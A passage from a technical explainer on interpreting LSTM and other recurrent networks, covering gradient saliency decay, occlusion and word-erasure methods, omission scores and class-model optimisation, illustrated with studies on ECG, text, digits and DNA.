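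Ismail and colleagues use the early block to introduce the problem, but the plain LSTM never learned to use that block. Nor did it learn three harder datasets, in which the block moved from sequence to sequence or was split into three pieces. Its accuracy on them was between 49.1% and 52.2%. The middle block is therefore the clearest test of whether the gradient fades.

The bidirectional result is odd because the backward network reads the early block last, so that block should be the easiest of the three for it. This may be because the readout took both networks' states at the final position, where the backward network has read only one input, but this is a guess.

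The overlap score is less informative than it looks. For an input $X$ and a saliency map $R$, it is

$$J = \frac{\sum_i \min(|x_i|, R_i)}{\sum_i \max(|x_i|, R_i)}$$

Because the score also counts the noise, a perfect map, with ones in the block and zeros elsewhere, would score only about 0.09 if the block filled a tenth of the input. A map with ones over the last five positions, all of them noise, would score about 0.04. A score of 0.000 therefore means that the saliency values, wherever they were in the input, were tiny compared with the readings.

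The other measure adds up the differences between the map and a reference with ones in the block, then divides by the size of the block. A blank map scores 1. The plain LSTM scored 1.006, 1.003 and 0.985 on the three blocks, so by this measure its maps were about as good as blank ones. The best network in the table scored 0.891. Both measures also depend on the map's scale, so a map in exactly the right place would score badly on both if its values were small enough.

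In the plotted maps, the plain LSTM's saliency for a sequence with a middle block falls only on the last few positions, which are all noise.

Fading cannot account for all of the low scores. The gradient has little distance to travel to a late block, yet the plain LSTM still reached only 0.019 there. Max pooling gives near-perfect accuracy on all three blocks, but its overlap never exceeds 0.002. With max pooling, the derivative for each memory unit enters the sequence at a single position and flows back from there. With mean pooling, the weight of 1/100 on each state makes the values small. The scores in the table do not separate these effects from fading.

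### How a correct derivative can miss the block

A saliency map can be blank over the middle block even when the derivative is correct. Suppose a memory with a constant forget gate of 0.95 adds up ten informative features at every position, and the sign of the final total decides the class. Every reading is random noise with a standard deviation of 1, and the block adds or subtracts 1, as in the experiments.

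A block over positions 31 to 70 shifts the final total up or down by about 37, while the noise has a standard deviation of about 10, so the classifier is right more than 99.9% of the time. A block over the first 30 positions shifts the total by only about 4, and accuracy falls to about 67%. This resembles the plain LSTM's results, although the two cases differ only in the block's distance from the end.

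The derivative of this total is the same for every sequence. About 79% of it falls on the last 30 positions and 19% on the middle block. The final readings are only noise, but changing one of them would move the total more than changing a reading in the block. The block decides the class because its 400 small effects move the total in the same direction, while the larger effects of the noise mostly cancel.

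So the map shows sensitivity correctly but is misleading about where the evidence was. A trained LSTM has changing gates and more paths for the derivative, and its maps were blanker than we would expect from this example. But high accuracy together with a blank block does not prove that the gradient was lost during backpropagation.

Ismail and colleagues also gave an LSTM images of handwritten digits, one row of 28 pixels at a time from top to bottom. They used only the digits 1, 6 and 7, which share some features and differ in certain rows. The LSTM's saliency decayed consistently towards the top rows, even for the 7, whose distinctive features come early. We can't tell from the maps alone whether the LSTM had lost the information from those rows or still depended on it. We would also need to test how accurately it classifies digits when the top rows are missing.

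### A rest period as a control

Brain scans provided a better test on real data. Ismail and colleagues used scans from the Human Connectome Project to train networks to identify a person's task from the activity of 360 brain regions. In one experiment, each sequence had 38 readings from a gambling or memory task followed by 10 from a rest period. Networks trained on the rest period alone performed at chance, so the rest period held no usable information about the task.

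The rest period made up about a fifth of each sequence, but Ismail and colleagues found that it contained more than 70% of the plain LSTM's most salient input values (the top 10%). Removing those values reduced the plain LSTM's accuracy by only 2%. Removing the values marked by the input-cell attention network's map instead reduced the plain LSTM's accuracy by 6%.

This comparison is stronger evidence than the overlap scores because it tests the plain LSTM directly. The network depended more on values identified using another network's map than on those ranked highest in its own. The derivatives at the rest period may well have been large, as they are at the end of the 0.95 memory, but a neuroscientist who used them to find the relevant brain activity would have mostly examined activity recorded at rest.

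### Two remedies that change the network

Input-cell attention shortens the route from early inputs to the score. A plain LSTM receives only $x_t$ at position $t$. The modified one receives a weighted mixture of all the inputs so far, which it computes from the matrix $X_t$ of those inputs:

$$A_t = \text{softmax}\big(W_2 \tanh(W_1 X_t^{\top})\big), \qquad M_t = A_t X_t$$

Each row of $A_t$ gives a weight to every position up to $t$, and the weights in a row sum to 1. $M_t$ can have several rows, each a different mixture of the inputs. In the experiments, these rows were averaged into one vector before being passed to the LSTM. The mixture at the last position includes $x_1$ directly, so the gradient can reach $x_1$ without passing through 99 forget gates. For a sequence of 100 positions, this adds 5,050 weights per row.

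When Ismail and colleagues applied input-cell attention only to the last 10 positions, saliency extended further back than in the plain LSTM but still faded at earlier positions, which supports this explanation of how the attention works.

The modified network replaces the plain LSTM, however, so its map explains the new network's decisions rather than the old one's. On the early block, accuracy rose from 53.4% to 100%, so the new network was using information that the old one had never learned to use. In the brain scans, the new network's map pointed to values that also mattered to the plain LSTM. The map can therefore suggest which values matter to the old network, but someone would still have to check by removing those values and running the old network again.

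Saliency-guided training keeps the LSTM's design but changes its weights. Ismail, Feizi and Corrada Bravo (2021), in *Improving Deep Learning Interpretability by Saliency Guided Training*, proposed it to make gradients small wherever the input is irrelevant. At each training step, the procedure ranks the input values by their gradients and replaces the lowest-ranked ones, a set share of the input, with random values from the same range. It then runs the network on both the original input $X$ and the altered input $\tilde{X}$, and minimises

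$$\mathcal{L}\big(f(X), y\big) + \lambda\, D_{KL}\big(f(X)\,\|\,f(\tilde{X})\big)$$

The first term is the usual classification loss. The second measures how far apart the two sets of class probabilities are, and is zero when they match. The network therefore learns to make the same prediction when noise replaces its low-gradient inputs. The procedure doubles the memory needed for the data, and on one image dataset it raised the time for a pass through the data from 24 to 75 seconds.

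If the forget gates give early positions in an LSTM small gradients from the start, saliency-guided training will keep replacing those positions and may teach the network to ignore them. However, when Ismail and colleagues compared early, middle and late blocks, they found that a normally trained LSTM detected later blocks better and that saliency-guided training removed this bias.

Their larger benchmark is less encouraging. It had ten synthetic datasets with 50 positions and 50 features, and the plain LSTM classified at least 99% of sequences correctly on all of them, so here a poor map can't be excused by a network at chance. They measured precision, the share of the marked saliency that fell on informative values, and recall, the share of the informative values' saliency that the map captured. Both are relative to a random ranking:

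| Network and method | Precision, normal training | Precision, saliency-guided | Recall, normal training | Recall, saliency-guided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain LSTM, gradient | −0.113 | −0.119 | −0.017 | 0.019 |
| Plain LSTM, integrated gradients | −0.083 | −0.024 | 0.062 | 0.121 |
| Input-cell attention, gradient | 0.060 | 0.118 | 0.075 | 0.136 |

The plain LSTM's gradient map was less precise than a random ranking before saliency-guided training and slightly less precise after it. A map can stop being biased toward late positions and still mark the wrong values. The training helped more when Ismail and colleagues combined it with integrated gradients or input-cell attention. It also helped a little on text. For a bidirectional LSTM trained on film reviews, removing the words with the highest gradient saliency lowered the predicted probability by an average of 0.240 after saliency-guided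 training, compared with 0.200 before.

Saliency-guided training also produces a different network, even when it fine-tunes one that is already trained. This isn't a problem if the hospital hasn't chosen a network yet and can deploy the new one, but it doesn't help a doctor who wants to know why the network already in use flagged a heartbeat.

Temporal saliency rescaling, also in Ismail's dissertation, does not change the network. *An Explainable Neural Radiomic Sequence Model with Spatiotemporal Continuity* (2025) describes the method in two steps. It masks one position at a time and adds up how much the whole saliency map changes. It then does the same for each feature within a position and multiplies the two results. An early position can score high because masking it changes the derivatives at later positions. But in a linear memory like the 0.95 example, masking changes no derivatives,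 so rescaling the plain gradient would give zero everywhere. Integrated gradients avoid this problem because masking a position changes its own attribution.

### Mamba and xLSTM

Newer recurrent networks still multiply their memory by a decay factor. In Mamba, a design that competes with the transformers behind most language models, the memory in each layer follows

$$h_t = A_t h_{t-1} + \Delta_t b_t(x_t)$$

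where $h_t$ is the memory itself and the entries of $A_t$ lie between 0 and 1. These entries depend on the current input but not on the previous memory, so within a layer the decay product governs every route from an early input to a later output.

In *Understanding and Mitigating Bottlenecks of State Space Models*, Wang, Cai and colleagues (2025) prove that the derivative of the output at one position with respect to an earlier input shrinks at least exponentially with the distance between them. The largest entry of $A_t$ anywhere in the sequence sets the rate. They also plotted the logarithm of the derivative against distance in Mamba networks of several sizes and found a nearly straight downward line before and during training. The fade is therefore partly built into the design, and can't be due solely to a network learning that recent words matter most.

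They also tested which positions the networks depend on by feeding 32 × 32 photographs to Mamba one pixel at a time, with random noise added at a few positions. Noise in the last 32 pixels cut accuracy from 67.4% to 12.6%, while noise in the first 32 cut it only to 65.8%. A transformer lost more accuracy from noise at the beginning than at the end.

The larger derivatives at late positions thus match how Mamba reacts to changes in its input. But the last 32 pixels are the bottom row of the photograph, which can hardly have supplied the evidence for most of Mamba's correct answers. As with the middle block, a network can be most sensitive to the end of a sequence while relying on evidence from elsewhere. Mamba does also forget early input to some extent. When Wang and colleagues hid a statement in a long document, a Mamba language model retrieved it less reliably the nearer the statement was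 to the beginning.

Gradients in Mamba have other problems besides fading. Rezaei Jafari, Montavon and colleagues (*MambaLRP*, 2024) tested attribution methods by removing inputs, starting once with the least relevant and once with the most relevant. The score is the gap between the two results. A higher score means a better ranking, and a random ranking scores about zero. On medical biographies, gradient times input scored −1.434 for their largest Mamba model, far worse than random.

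They trace this to places where the attributions stop adding up to the output. Mamba often multiplies two signals that both depend on the input, and gradient times input counts such a product twice. If both signals equal an input of 3, the output is 9, but the derivative is 6 and gradient times input is 18. Their remedy changes only the backward pass, treating half of each such product as a constant, along with the whole of $A_t$ and the other input-dependent parameters of the memory. On the same biographies, the score rose to 7.083. Unlike input-cell attention and saliency-guided training, this method explains the original network.

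With the corrected backward pass, Rezaei Jafari and colleagues found relevant words throughout documents of up to 8,192 tokens (words or pieces of words), although the last few tokens still received the most relevance. This is compatible with the exponential decay that Wang and colleagues prove, because the decay can be very slow. A memory entry that keeps 99.99% of its value at each step still has 44% of it after 8,192 steps. *Characterizing Mamba's Selective Memory using Auto-Encoders* describes a recency bias in Mamba's memory, but *First-Token Attraction in Mamba Dynamics* (2026) gives a theoretical reason why the start of the sequence may matter too. In an idealised deep Mamba, all token representations move towards that of the first token.

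*xLSTM* (2024) introduced the closest descendant of the LSTM, also called xLSTM. According to *Distil-xLSTM* (2025), this model replaces the squashing function in the gates with an exponential, adds states that keep the numbers from overflowing, and has a version whose memory is a matrix. That version still multiplies the old memory by a forget gate before adding to it, and Wang and colleagues list xLSTM among the designs with built-in decay. Its gradients should therefore fade whenever its gates are low, but nobody appears to have published a test of gradient maps on xLSTM itself.

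## What does covering part of a sequence show?

Occlusion covers part of the input and runs the network forwards again. It uses no derivatives, so no gradient can fade on its way back to an early position. Zeiler and Fergus (2013) introduced the method for photographs in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, to find out whether their network recognised the object in a picture or relied on the surroundings.

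### A grey square on a photograph

Zeiler and Fergus moved a grey square across a photograph and recorded the network's probability for the correct class at each position. In a picture of a Pomeranian with a ball, the probability of "pomeranian" fell sharply when the square covered the dog's face. The network still predicted "pomeranian" for most positions, but it predicted "tennis ball" when the face was hidden and the ball was visible.

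Because these values are probabilities rather than class scores, part of the fall for "pomeranian" could come from a higher score for the ball.

In another photograph, of a car, the strongest response in the network's fifth layer was to the lettering on the bodywork, but the probability of the correct class depended most on the wheel. A strong response inside a network does not guarantee that the decision depends on it, so it is worth testing the output directly.

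Zeiler and Fergus show only three photographs. The size of the square also affects the result. When Ancona and colleagues repeated the procedure with patches of several sizes, the map concentrated on the main subject only for the larger patches.

### The algorithm for a sequence

Van der Westhuizen and Lasenby (2018), in *Techniques for visualizing LSTMs applied to electrocardiograms*, replaced the square with a window that slides along the sequence. Their procedure has five steps:

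1. Choose a window width $w$ and a replacement value $k$.
2. Start with a window that covers only the first position, and slide it one position at a time until it covers only the last. Windows at the two ends are shorter than $w$, so every position falls inside exactly $w$ windows.
3. For each window, replace the readings inside it with $k$, run the LSTM on the whole altered sequence and record the class score.
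4. For each position, add up the class scores from all the runs that left it uncovered.
5. Rescale the totals so that the lowest is 0 and the highest is 1.

The fourth step looks roundabout, but it amounts to averaging the falls in the class score. If $s_j$ is the score with window $W_j$ covered, the total for position $t$ is

$$v_t = \sum_{j:\, t \notin W_j} s_j = \sum_j s_j - \sum_{j:\, t \in W_j} s_j$$

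The first sum on the right is the same for every position, and the second always has $w$ terms, so a position has a high total when the score was low in the runs that covered it. Without the shortened windows, the first position would fall inside only one window, and its total would contain $w-1$ more scores than the total for a position in the middle. If the scores were positive, both ends of every sequence would look important.

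The rescaling discards the size of the effect. The most important position in every map gets a 1, whether covering it destroyed the classification or barely changed it.

The procedure takes $T + w - 1$ forward passes, or 240 for a heartbeat of 216 readings and a window of 25. A gradient map takes one forward and one backward pass. If the LSTM reads in one direction, its states before the window are the same as in the original run, and reusing them avoids about half of the computation.

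Moving the window further each time also saves passes. *Interpretation of Time-Series Deep Models* (2023) describes a version that sets a tenth of the sequence to zero at once. Ten such windows side by side would need only ten passes, but every position in a window would get the same score. Covering each entry of every input vector separately takes many more passes. *Evaluating Attribution Methods using White-Box LSTMs* (2020) scores the entries this way and combines them into one score per position. For a 20-word sentence with 60-number embeddings, this means 1,200 passes instead of 20.

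*Time to Focus* (Mercier, Bhatt and colleagues, 2022) compared gradient methods with methods that alter the input, using convolutional networks that classify time series. The gradient methods ran faster, but the methods that alter the input did better on a test that itself occludes parts of the input. That test favors occlusion because occlusion makes its maps in a similar way.

### How a disturbance travels

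In a convolutional network, each unit in the first layer depends on only a small neighbourhood of the input. If the filters are three positions wide, changing one input position can affect three positions in the first layer, five in the second and seven in the third. The effect stays within this region until a later layer combines the whole input. *CBinfer* (2018) speeds up video processing by recomputing only the parts of each layer that have changed since the last frame. In its test, once the program ignored very small changes, the changed regions neither spread out nor vanished in deeper layers.

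In an LSTM, covering position $t$ can alter the state at $t$ and every state after it. The gates at later positions depend on the hidden state, so the network also processes the uncovered inputs there differently. A bidirectional LSTM also reads the sequence backwards, so covering one position can alter the states at every position.

This lets occlusion detect words that act on other words, such as a "but" that erases earlier praise. Suppose the praise adds 3 to the memory and the complaint after "but" subtracts 1. The memory normally keeps 90% of its value at each step, but at "but" it keeps only 10% and nothing is added. The memory falls from 3 to 0.3 and ends at 0.9 × 0.3 − 1 = −0.73. If a neutral word replaces "but", the memory falls from 3 to 2.7 and ends at 0.9 × 2.7 − 1 = 1.43. Covering "but" therefore changes the final value by 2.16, more than covering the praise (0.27) or the complaint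 (1.00).

Occlusion can mislead because the replacement value also affects the gates. An LSTM keeps updating its memory while it reads zeros. Suppose its forget gate is 0.99 for ordinary readings and 0.7 for zeros. Over ten ordinary readings the memory keeps about 90% of its earlier content, but over ten zeros it keeps less than 3%. Covering a stretch near the end would then erase nearly all of the evidence from the beginning, and the map would mark the end as important even though the evidence came from the beginning.

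### Deleting a position or replacing it

Deleting the position requires no replacement value, but it shortens the sequence. In the five-step memory with input (3, 0, 0, 0, 0.5), replacing the second input with zero changes nothing, because it is already zero. Deleting it raises the final memory from 2.468 to 2.687, because the first input now decays three times instead of four. The change in timing can therefore cause part of any effect of deletion.

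Deleting a word from text often does little harm. "The dog is running" is as ordinary a sentence as "the black dog is running". In DNA, deleting a letter changes the spacing between the letters on either side, which may affect protein binding. In a heartbeat recording, deleting readings brings the waves closer together, and the distance between them is itself a medical sign.

Replacing part of a sequence preserves its timing, but the network still reads the replacement. *Small Language Models for Tabular Data* (2022) covers one to four characters at a time with a symbol that never occurs in the data, so that the replacement cannot bring in unwanted information. But the network has never learned how to handle that symbol. If the symbol has its own entry in a one-hot code, that entry is zero throughout training, so the ordinary loss never adjusts the weights attached to it. Those weights keep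 their random starting values unless something else, such as weight decay, shrinks them.

For handwritten digits, zero is a natural choice because it is the value of the blank background, so covering a stroke with zeros removes the ink. But covering background with zeros changes nothing. A network may tell a 4 from a 9 partly by the gap at the top of the 4, and occlusion with zeros can't show that the gap matters.

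Zero is a meaningful reading in a heartbeat. Van der Westhuizen and Lasenby filtered their ECG signals to keep only frequencies between 3 and 45 Hz, which leaves a trace that swings above and below zero. A stretch of zeros resembles a pause in the heart's electrical activity, and a missing wave can be a symptom. Where the window cuts through a peak, it also makes the trace jump to zero in a single step. The network may never have been trained on such a jump in an unpaced heartbeat, and it may even have learned to associate a narrow, steep edge with a pacemaker spike. The score for "normal" could then fall because the window added evidence for another class, even though the readings under it had contributed little.

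Other replacement values have drawbacks too. The mean also produces a flat stretch with edges. *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016) describes a version for photographs that uses random pixels instead of grey. Feature permutation, one of the methods in *Benchmarking Deep Learning Interpretability in Time Series Predictions* (2020), swaps in values of the same feature from other examples. Each value is realistic, but the combination may not be. A value from another example can also carry evidence for that example's class.

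The effect of a replacement value can also depend on the class being explained. If the examples of one class are mostly flat, inserting a flat stretch may raise that class's score and lower the others. *Class-Dependent Perturbation Effects in Evaluating Time Series Attributions* (2025) studies these differences on four sensor datasets, using six established ways of altering the input and a range of constant values.

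Van der Westhuizen and Lasenby concluded that the best replacement value depends on the task. They also tried a learned mask, with an optimiser choosing where and how much to cover. A simpler precaution is to repeat the occlusion with several replacement values. If a position matters under only one of them, its apparent importance may come from the replacement value.

### When the evidence appears twice

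Even a perfect replacement value would not help with the review that says "dreadful" twice, because removing either word alone changes nothing. The five-step memory, with the rule $c_t = 0.9\,c_{t-1} + x_t$ and score $\tanh(c_5)$, behaves similarly when the input is (3, 0, 0, 3, 0). Zero is a neutral replacement here because it adds nothing and leaves the decay unchanged.

| Covered | Final memory | Score | Fall in score |
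|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4.668 | 1.000 | |
| Position 1 | 2.700 | 0.991 | 0.009 |
| Position 4 | 1.968 | 0.962 | 0.038 |
| Positions 1 and 4 | 0 | 0 | 1.000 |

The two inputs produce the whole score, but covering them one at a time accounts for less than 5% of it, because either input alone pushes the memory far enough along the tanh curve to bring the score close to 1. A review that praises a film in five sentences could therefore produce a nearly blank occlusion map, while a review with a single word of praise produces a map that clearly highlights that word. A small fall in the score shows that the network could do without a position given the rest of the sequence, not that it ignored the position.

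In this example, a window of four positions can cover both inputs at once, so a wider window seems an obvious remedy. The next table gives the average fall over all the windows that cover each position, before any rescaling.

| Position | Input | Window of 1 | Window of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0.009 | 0.257 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.264 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.271 |
| 4 | 3 | 0.038 | 0.279 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0.029 |

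The wide window detects the joint effect but spreads it over the positions in between, so the empty positions 2 and 3 rank above position 1, which supplied half of the input. The narrow window ranks the positions correctly, but its values don't show that the two inputs produced the whole score.

Covering positions in pairs would find the answer here, but a heartbeat of 216 readings has 23,220 pairs, and evidence that occurs three times would require covering positions in threes.

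### Erasing words from a review

Two of the researchers behind the saliency maps of "I hate the movie" later tried removal instead. Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016), in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, trained the same three kinds of network, again on the Stanford Sentiment Treebank. With five classes to choose from, the simple network was right on 45.3% of sentences, the LSTM on 50.1% and the bidirectional LSTM on 52.6%. Li and colleagues then erased one word at a time and measured the relative change in $L = -\log P$, where $P$ is the probability of the correct class:

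$$I(\text{word}) = \text{average of } \frac{L_{\text{erased}} - L_{\text{full}}}{L_{\text{full}}}$$

The average runs over all test sentences that contain the word. The printed formula has the opposite sign from the reported scores, which are positive when erasing a word hurts the prediction. Li and colleagues set erased embedding entries to zero but do not specify whether an erased word is replaced by a zero vector or removed from the sequence.

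| Word | Simple recurrent | LSTM | Bidirectional LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| greatest | 0.742 | 5.593 | 9.463 |
| worst | 0.967 | 4.698 | 7.739 |
| hated | 4.338 | 3.512 | 6.557 |
| disaster | 0.021 | 3.362 | 3.728 |

For most of the ten sentiment words that Li and colleagues list, the bidirectional LSTM has the highest score and the simple network the lowest. They infer that LSTMs are more sensitive to such words, and again attribute this to the gates.

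Much of this difference could come from the measure itself, because dividing by $L_{\text{full}}$ inflates the score when the network is confident. If erasing a word lowers the probability of the correct class from 0.9 to 0.5, the word scores 5.6, but if the probability falls from 0.99 to 0.5, it scores 68. A more confident network will tend to have higher scores, even if erasing the word leaves both networks at the same probability. The highest score for the bidirectional LSTM, 104 for "masterpiece", probably reflects near-certainty as well as the strength of the word.

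Some words had negative scores, which means that the network did better without them. The lowest score for the bidirectional LSTM was −0.90, for "revelatory" in "flat, but with a revelatory performance by michelle williams", a sentence with a negative label. Removing a word with that score would raise the probability of the correct class from 0.10 to about 0.79, for example. Other cases included "bonehead" in a sentence praising "the smartest bonehead comedy of the summer". These are some of the most useful results in the study, because they show that the network relied on a word's usual sentiment even when the context had cancelled or reversed it.

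Li and colleagues also looked for the smallest set of words whose removal changes the predicted class, which accounts for repeated evidence. In the five-step memory, if a score above 0.5 meant "positive", the smallest set would be positions 1 and 4. Checking every set of words takes too long, so they trained a second network by trial and error to choose the words. It received a reward of $1/n$ for changing the class by removing $n$ words and nothing if the class stayed the same, with an extra term that favoured removing neighbouring words together. This method is approximate, so a smaller set may exist.

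Li and colleagues applied this method to hotel reviews with separate ratings for rooms, service, value and location. A bidirectional LSTM needed more removals than a network with an attention readout, and the removed passages sometimes concerned a different aspect of the hotel. They conclude that the attention network is easier to interpret. But the LSTM predicted the correct room rating, out of five possible ratings, in only 29.8% of cases, compared with 39.4% for the attention network. With accuracy that low, the LSTM may well have judged the rooms by what guests wrote about the staff, in which case the passages about other aspects correctly showed what it relied on.

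Chawla, Sahu and Anand (2017), in *Investigating how well contextual features are captured by bi-directional recurrent neural network*, kept the length of the sentence fixed by replacing each word's embedding with a random one. Their networks labelled the names of people, places and organisations in text. In a news sentence about a Czech party, an opening bracket had the highest score for the LSTM, at 9.4, followed by a comma at 8.4. "Ruling" scored 2.5 and "vice-chairman" 1.4. Chawla and colleagues suggest that brackets often accompany the names of organisations, so the bracket may have been a real clue. A different random embedding could also have given a different score, so it would be worth repeating the test with several.

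### Omission scores

Kádár, Chrupała and Alishahi (2017), in *Representation of Linguistic Form and Function in Recurrent Neural Networks*, deleted each word and compared the network's final hidden state with and without it:

$$\text{omission}(i, S) = 1 - \cos\big(h_{\text{end}}(S),\, h_{\text{end}}(S_{\setminus i})\big)$$

Here $S_{\setminus i}$ is the sentence $S$ without its $i$-th word. The cosine is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction, so the omission score is zero when deleting the word leaves the direction unchanged. Kádár and colleagues used gated recurrent networks and noted that the same calculation works for LSTMs.

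They trained one network to predict the features of a photograph from its caption, and others to predict the next word in the caption. For "a baby sits on a bed laughing with a laptop computer open", the photograph network's scores were highest for "baby" and "bed". It could also retrieve the picture that best matched a caption, which showed directly what removing a word changed. With the full caption it retrieved a baby on a bed with a laptop, and without "baby" it retrieved a man lying on a bed.

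Position affected omission scores far more in the networks that predict words. Kádár and colleagues fitted a statistical model that predicts a word's omission score from the word alone, then added its position in the sentence. Adding position raised the share of variance explained from 36% to 59% for a network that only predicted words, but only from 49% to 51% for the photograph network. Words near the end scored higher in word prediction, where the latest words are the most useful. The photograph network gave extra weight to the start of the caption, where the main objects tend to be. Recurrent networks therefore have no fixed preference for late positions, and the task can matter more than the order in which they read the words.

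Nouns such as "dog" and "laptop" had low scores when they came second in a pair joined by "and". Kádár and colleagues think that the second noun shares its contribution with the first. If so, this could be another case of the redundancy problem, and deleting both nouns together would test that.

An omission score measures how much deleting a word changes the direction of the hidden state, but the class score can change by a different amount. Suppose the readout uses only the first of two hidden values. If deleting a word changes the state from (1, 1) to (1, −1), the omission score is 1 but the class score stays the same. If the deletion instead changes the state to (0.5, 0.5), the omission score is zero because the direction is unchanged, although the readout's input has halved. To find which positions influenced a classification, one should therefore record the class score.

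### A heartbeat classifier with two branches

When a classifier combines an LSTM with another network, researchers also have to decide which part to test. *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks for Single-Lead ECG Arrhythmia Classification* (Vijayarangan, Murugesan and colleagues, 2020) uses a classifier that passes two seconds of ECG, or 720 readings, through a convolutional network and an LSTM in parallel. The convolutional network produces 640 numbers and the LSTM produces 40. Three further layers use all 680 to classify the ECG as one of eight heart rhythms. The classifier was right 97% of the time.

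Vijayarangan and colleagues considered sliding a fixed-width window along the signal, but used a learned mask instead to avoid setting the window's position and width by trial and error. They applied the mask method to the LSTM followed by the final layers, without the convolutional branch. For the convolutional branch, they used a different method on a smaller network with 4 main building blocks instead of 15. They chose signals that the networks had classified correctly with the highest confidence.

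The two maps often differed. For normal rhythms, the LSTM's map marked the main spike and the small waves before and after it, while the convolutional map marked mostly the spike. For premature ventricular contractions, which are early beats that start in the heart's lower chambers, the LSTM's map marked the abnormal beat and the convolutional map marked its neighbours. Vijayarangan and colleagues compared the maps by eye with medical textbooks and found that the maps agreed with the textbooks.

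Agreement with a textbook is weak evidence that a map is faithful. More basically, neither map came from the combined classifier that was right 97% of the time. Its final layers could have relied almost entirely on the 640 convolutional numbers rather than on the LSTM. Covering parts of the signal and running the complete classifier would have tested which parts affected its decisions.

The LSTM also took in 72 readings at each step, so it processed the two seconds in only ten steps of a fifth of a second each. A whole spike can fit within one step. How the LSTM responds to differences between readings within a step depends on the weights it applies to them, and its memory only carries information from one step to the next.

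## Can an LSTM produce a typical input for a class?

Occlusion and gradient saliency both need an input to explain. A class model needs only a trained network and a class, and uses optimisation to construct an input that scores highly for that class. This input describes the class as the network has learned it. It might show a doctor what raises the score for paced beats in general, and whether a cardiologist would recognise that pattern, but it can't show which readings in one patient's heartbeat mattered.

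### Climbing the class score

Simonyan and colleagues search for the image $I$ that maximises

$$S_c(I) - \lambda \|I\|_2^2$$

The first term is the class score. The second is the sum of the squared pixel values multiplied by a constant $\lambda$, so larger values improve the objective only if they raise the score by more than they raise this penalty. Without the penalty, the score could often keep rising as the pixel values grew.

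The procedure resembles training, except that the weights stay fixed and the input changes:

1. Start from an image of zeros. Simonyan and colleagues had subtracted the average training image from every photograph, so zeros stand for that average.
2. Run the network forwards and compute the class score.
3. Run a backward pass to get the derivative of the score with respect to each pixel value.
4. Move every pixel value a small step uphill, $x \leftarrow x + \eta\,(\partial S_c/\partial x - 2\lambda x)$, where $\eta$ sets the size of the step.
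5. Repeat until the objective stops rising, then add the average image back.

The search finds only a local maximum, so a different starting image can lead to a different class model.

One could instead search the training data for the highest-scoring example. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) favours optimisation because it separates the features that cause the network's behaviour from those that only occur alongside them. If every photograph of a boat contains water, the highest-scoring photograph will contain water whether or not the network uses it. A class model should contain water only if water raises the score.

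Simonyan and colleagues obtained understandable pictures for several classes, each combining different aspects of the class's appearance, but they did not look much like typical photographs. *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (2017) describes such class models as often unnatural and mostly grey, with a few edges and patches of colour at strategic places. The penalty pulls every pixel towards zero, so only those that raise the score enough keep a colour.

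The objective uses the score before the softmax because a class's probability also rises when the other scores fall. Suppose two classes have scores $S_1 = x_1$ and $S_2 = x_2$. Maximising $S_1$ with the penalty gives a positive $x_1$ and leaves $x_2$ at zero. Maximising the probability $P_1$ with the same penalty gives $x_2 = -x_1$, so half of the class model for class 1 only lowers the score of class 2. Simonyan and colleagues also tried maximising probabilities and found the results less visually prominent.

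Adding the same quantity to every class's score leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so the usual training loss does not constrain this shift. A class model that maximizes the score can therefore contain patterns that raise all the scores equally and have no effect on the classification.

### A class model as its own gradient map

At a maximum the derivative of the objective is zero, which means that

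$$x^*_i = \frac{1}{2\lambda}\left.\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x_i}\right|_{x^*}$$

Each value in a finished class model is the derivative of the score with respect to that value, multiplied by a constant. The class model is therefore proportional to its own signed gradient map, so anything that makes gradients uneven across positions also makes the class model uneven.

For the five-step memory, with $c_t = 0.9\,c_{t-1} + x_t$ and score $\tanh(c_5)$, the class model at $\lambda = 0.1$ is (0.34, 0.38, 0.42, 0.47, 0.52), which scores 0.946. The earlier input (3, 0, 0, 0, 0.5) scores 0.986, but its penalty is 0.925, compared with 0.094 for the class model. Squaring penalises one large value far more than several small ones, so the optimum spreads over all five positions and rises towards the end. The class model would have this shape even if every real example of the class had a single spike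 at the first position.

The same thing happens in the memory that keeps 95% of its value at each step and classifies noise sequences by a block at positions 31 to 70. Its score is a weighted sum, so its class model has the same shape as the weights and is concentrated in the last 30 positions, which held only noise in training. A class model can therefore be a correct solution for an accurate network and still look nothing like the network's training examples.

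### Noise for heartbeats and digits

Van der Westhuizen and Lasenby applied Simonyan and colleagues' objective to two LSTMs, one trained on ECG beats and the other on handwritten digits, which it read one pixel at a time. Both LSTMs were more than 98% accurate. Van der Westhuizen and Lasenby started from random values, chose $\lambda = 0.3$ by trial and error, and optimised the input with RMSProp, which divides each step by the recent size of the gradient. They used the score before the softmax, as Simonyan and colleagues recommend. On both datasets the optimisation converged to signals they could not interpret.

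The digits are the more telling failure, because anyone can recognise a 3.

Van der Westhuizen and Lasenby think the likely cause is that training covers only part of the input space. A digit image has 784 pixels, and most combinations of pixel values look like static. The training data don't determine the scores for static, so an optimiser can find static that happens to score highly. These are called fooling inputs. In *Deep saliency*, He and Pugeault (2018) describe how earlier researchers used gradient ascent and an evolutionary algorithm to find patterns that image networks assigned to a class with high confidence.

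This explanation is plausible, but it is not specific to LSTMs. Fooling inputs exist for image networks too, yet Simonyan and colleagues got understandable pictures with the same penalty. The difference could come from the recurrent design, the data (they trained on 1.2 million photographs) or details of the optimisation. A convolutional network trained on the same heartbeats and digits would have helped to distinguish these causes, but the trial did not include one.

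### A comparison on DNA

Lanchantin and colleagues compared network designs on the same 108 datasets. Each dataset covers one DNA-binding protein and has an average of 30,819 training sequences of 101 letters. Half of the sequences bind the protein. The other half are shuffled versions that keep the same counts of neighbouring letter pairs, so a network can't succeed just by counting letters or pairs.

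For every dataset, they trained a convolutional network, a bidirectional LSTM and a hybrid that passes the letters through a convolutional layer and then an LSTM. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a network scores a randomly chosen binding sequence above a randomly chosen non-binding one. AUC is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking.

They then used a program called Tomtom to check whether the patterns from each method matched known motifs in JASPAR, a database that covers 57 of the 108 datasets.

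| | Convolutional | LSTM | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean AUC | 0.902 | 0.876 | 0.925 |
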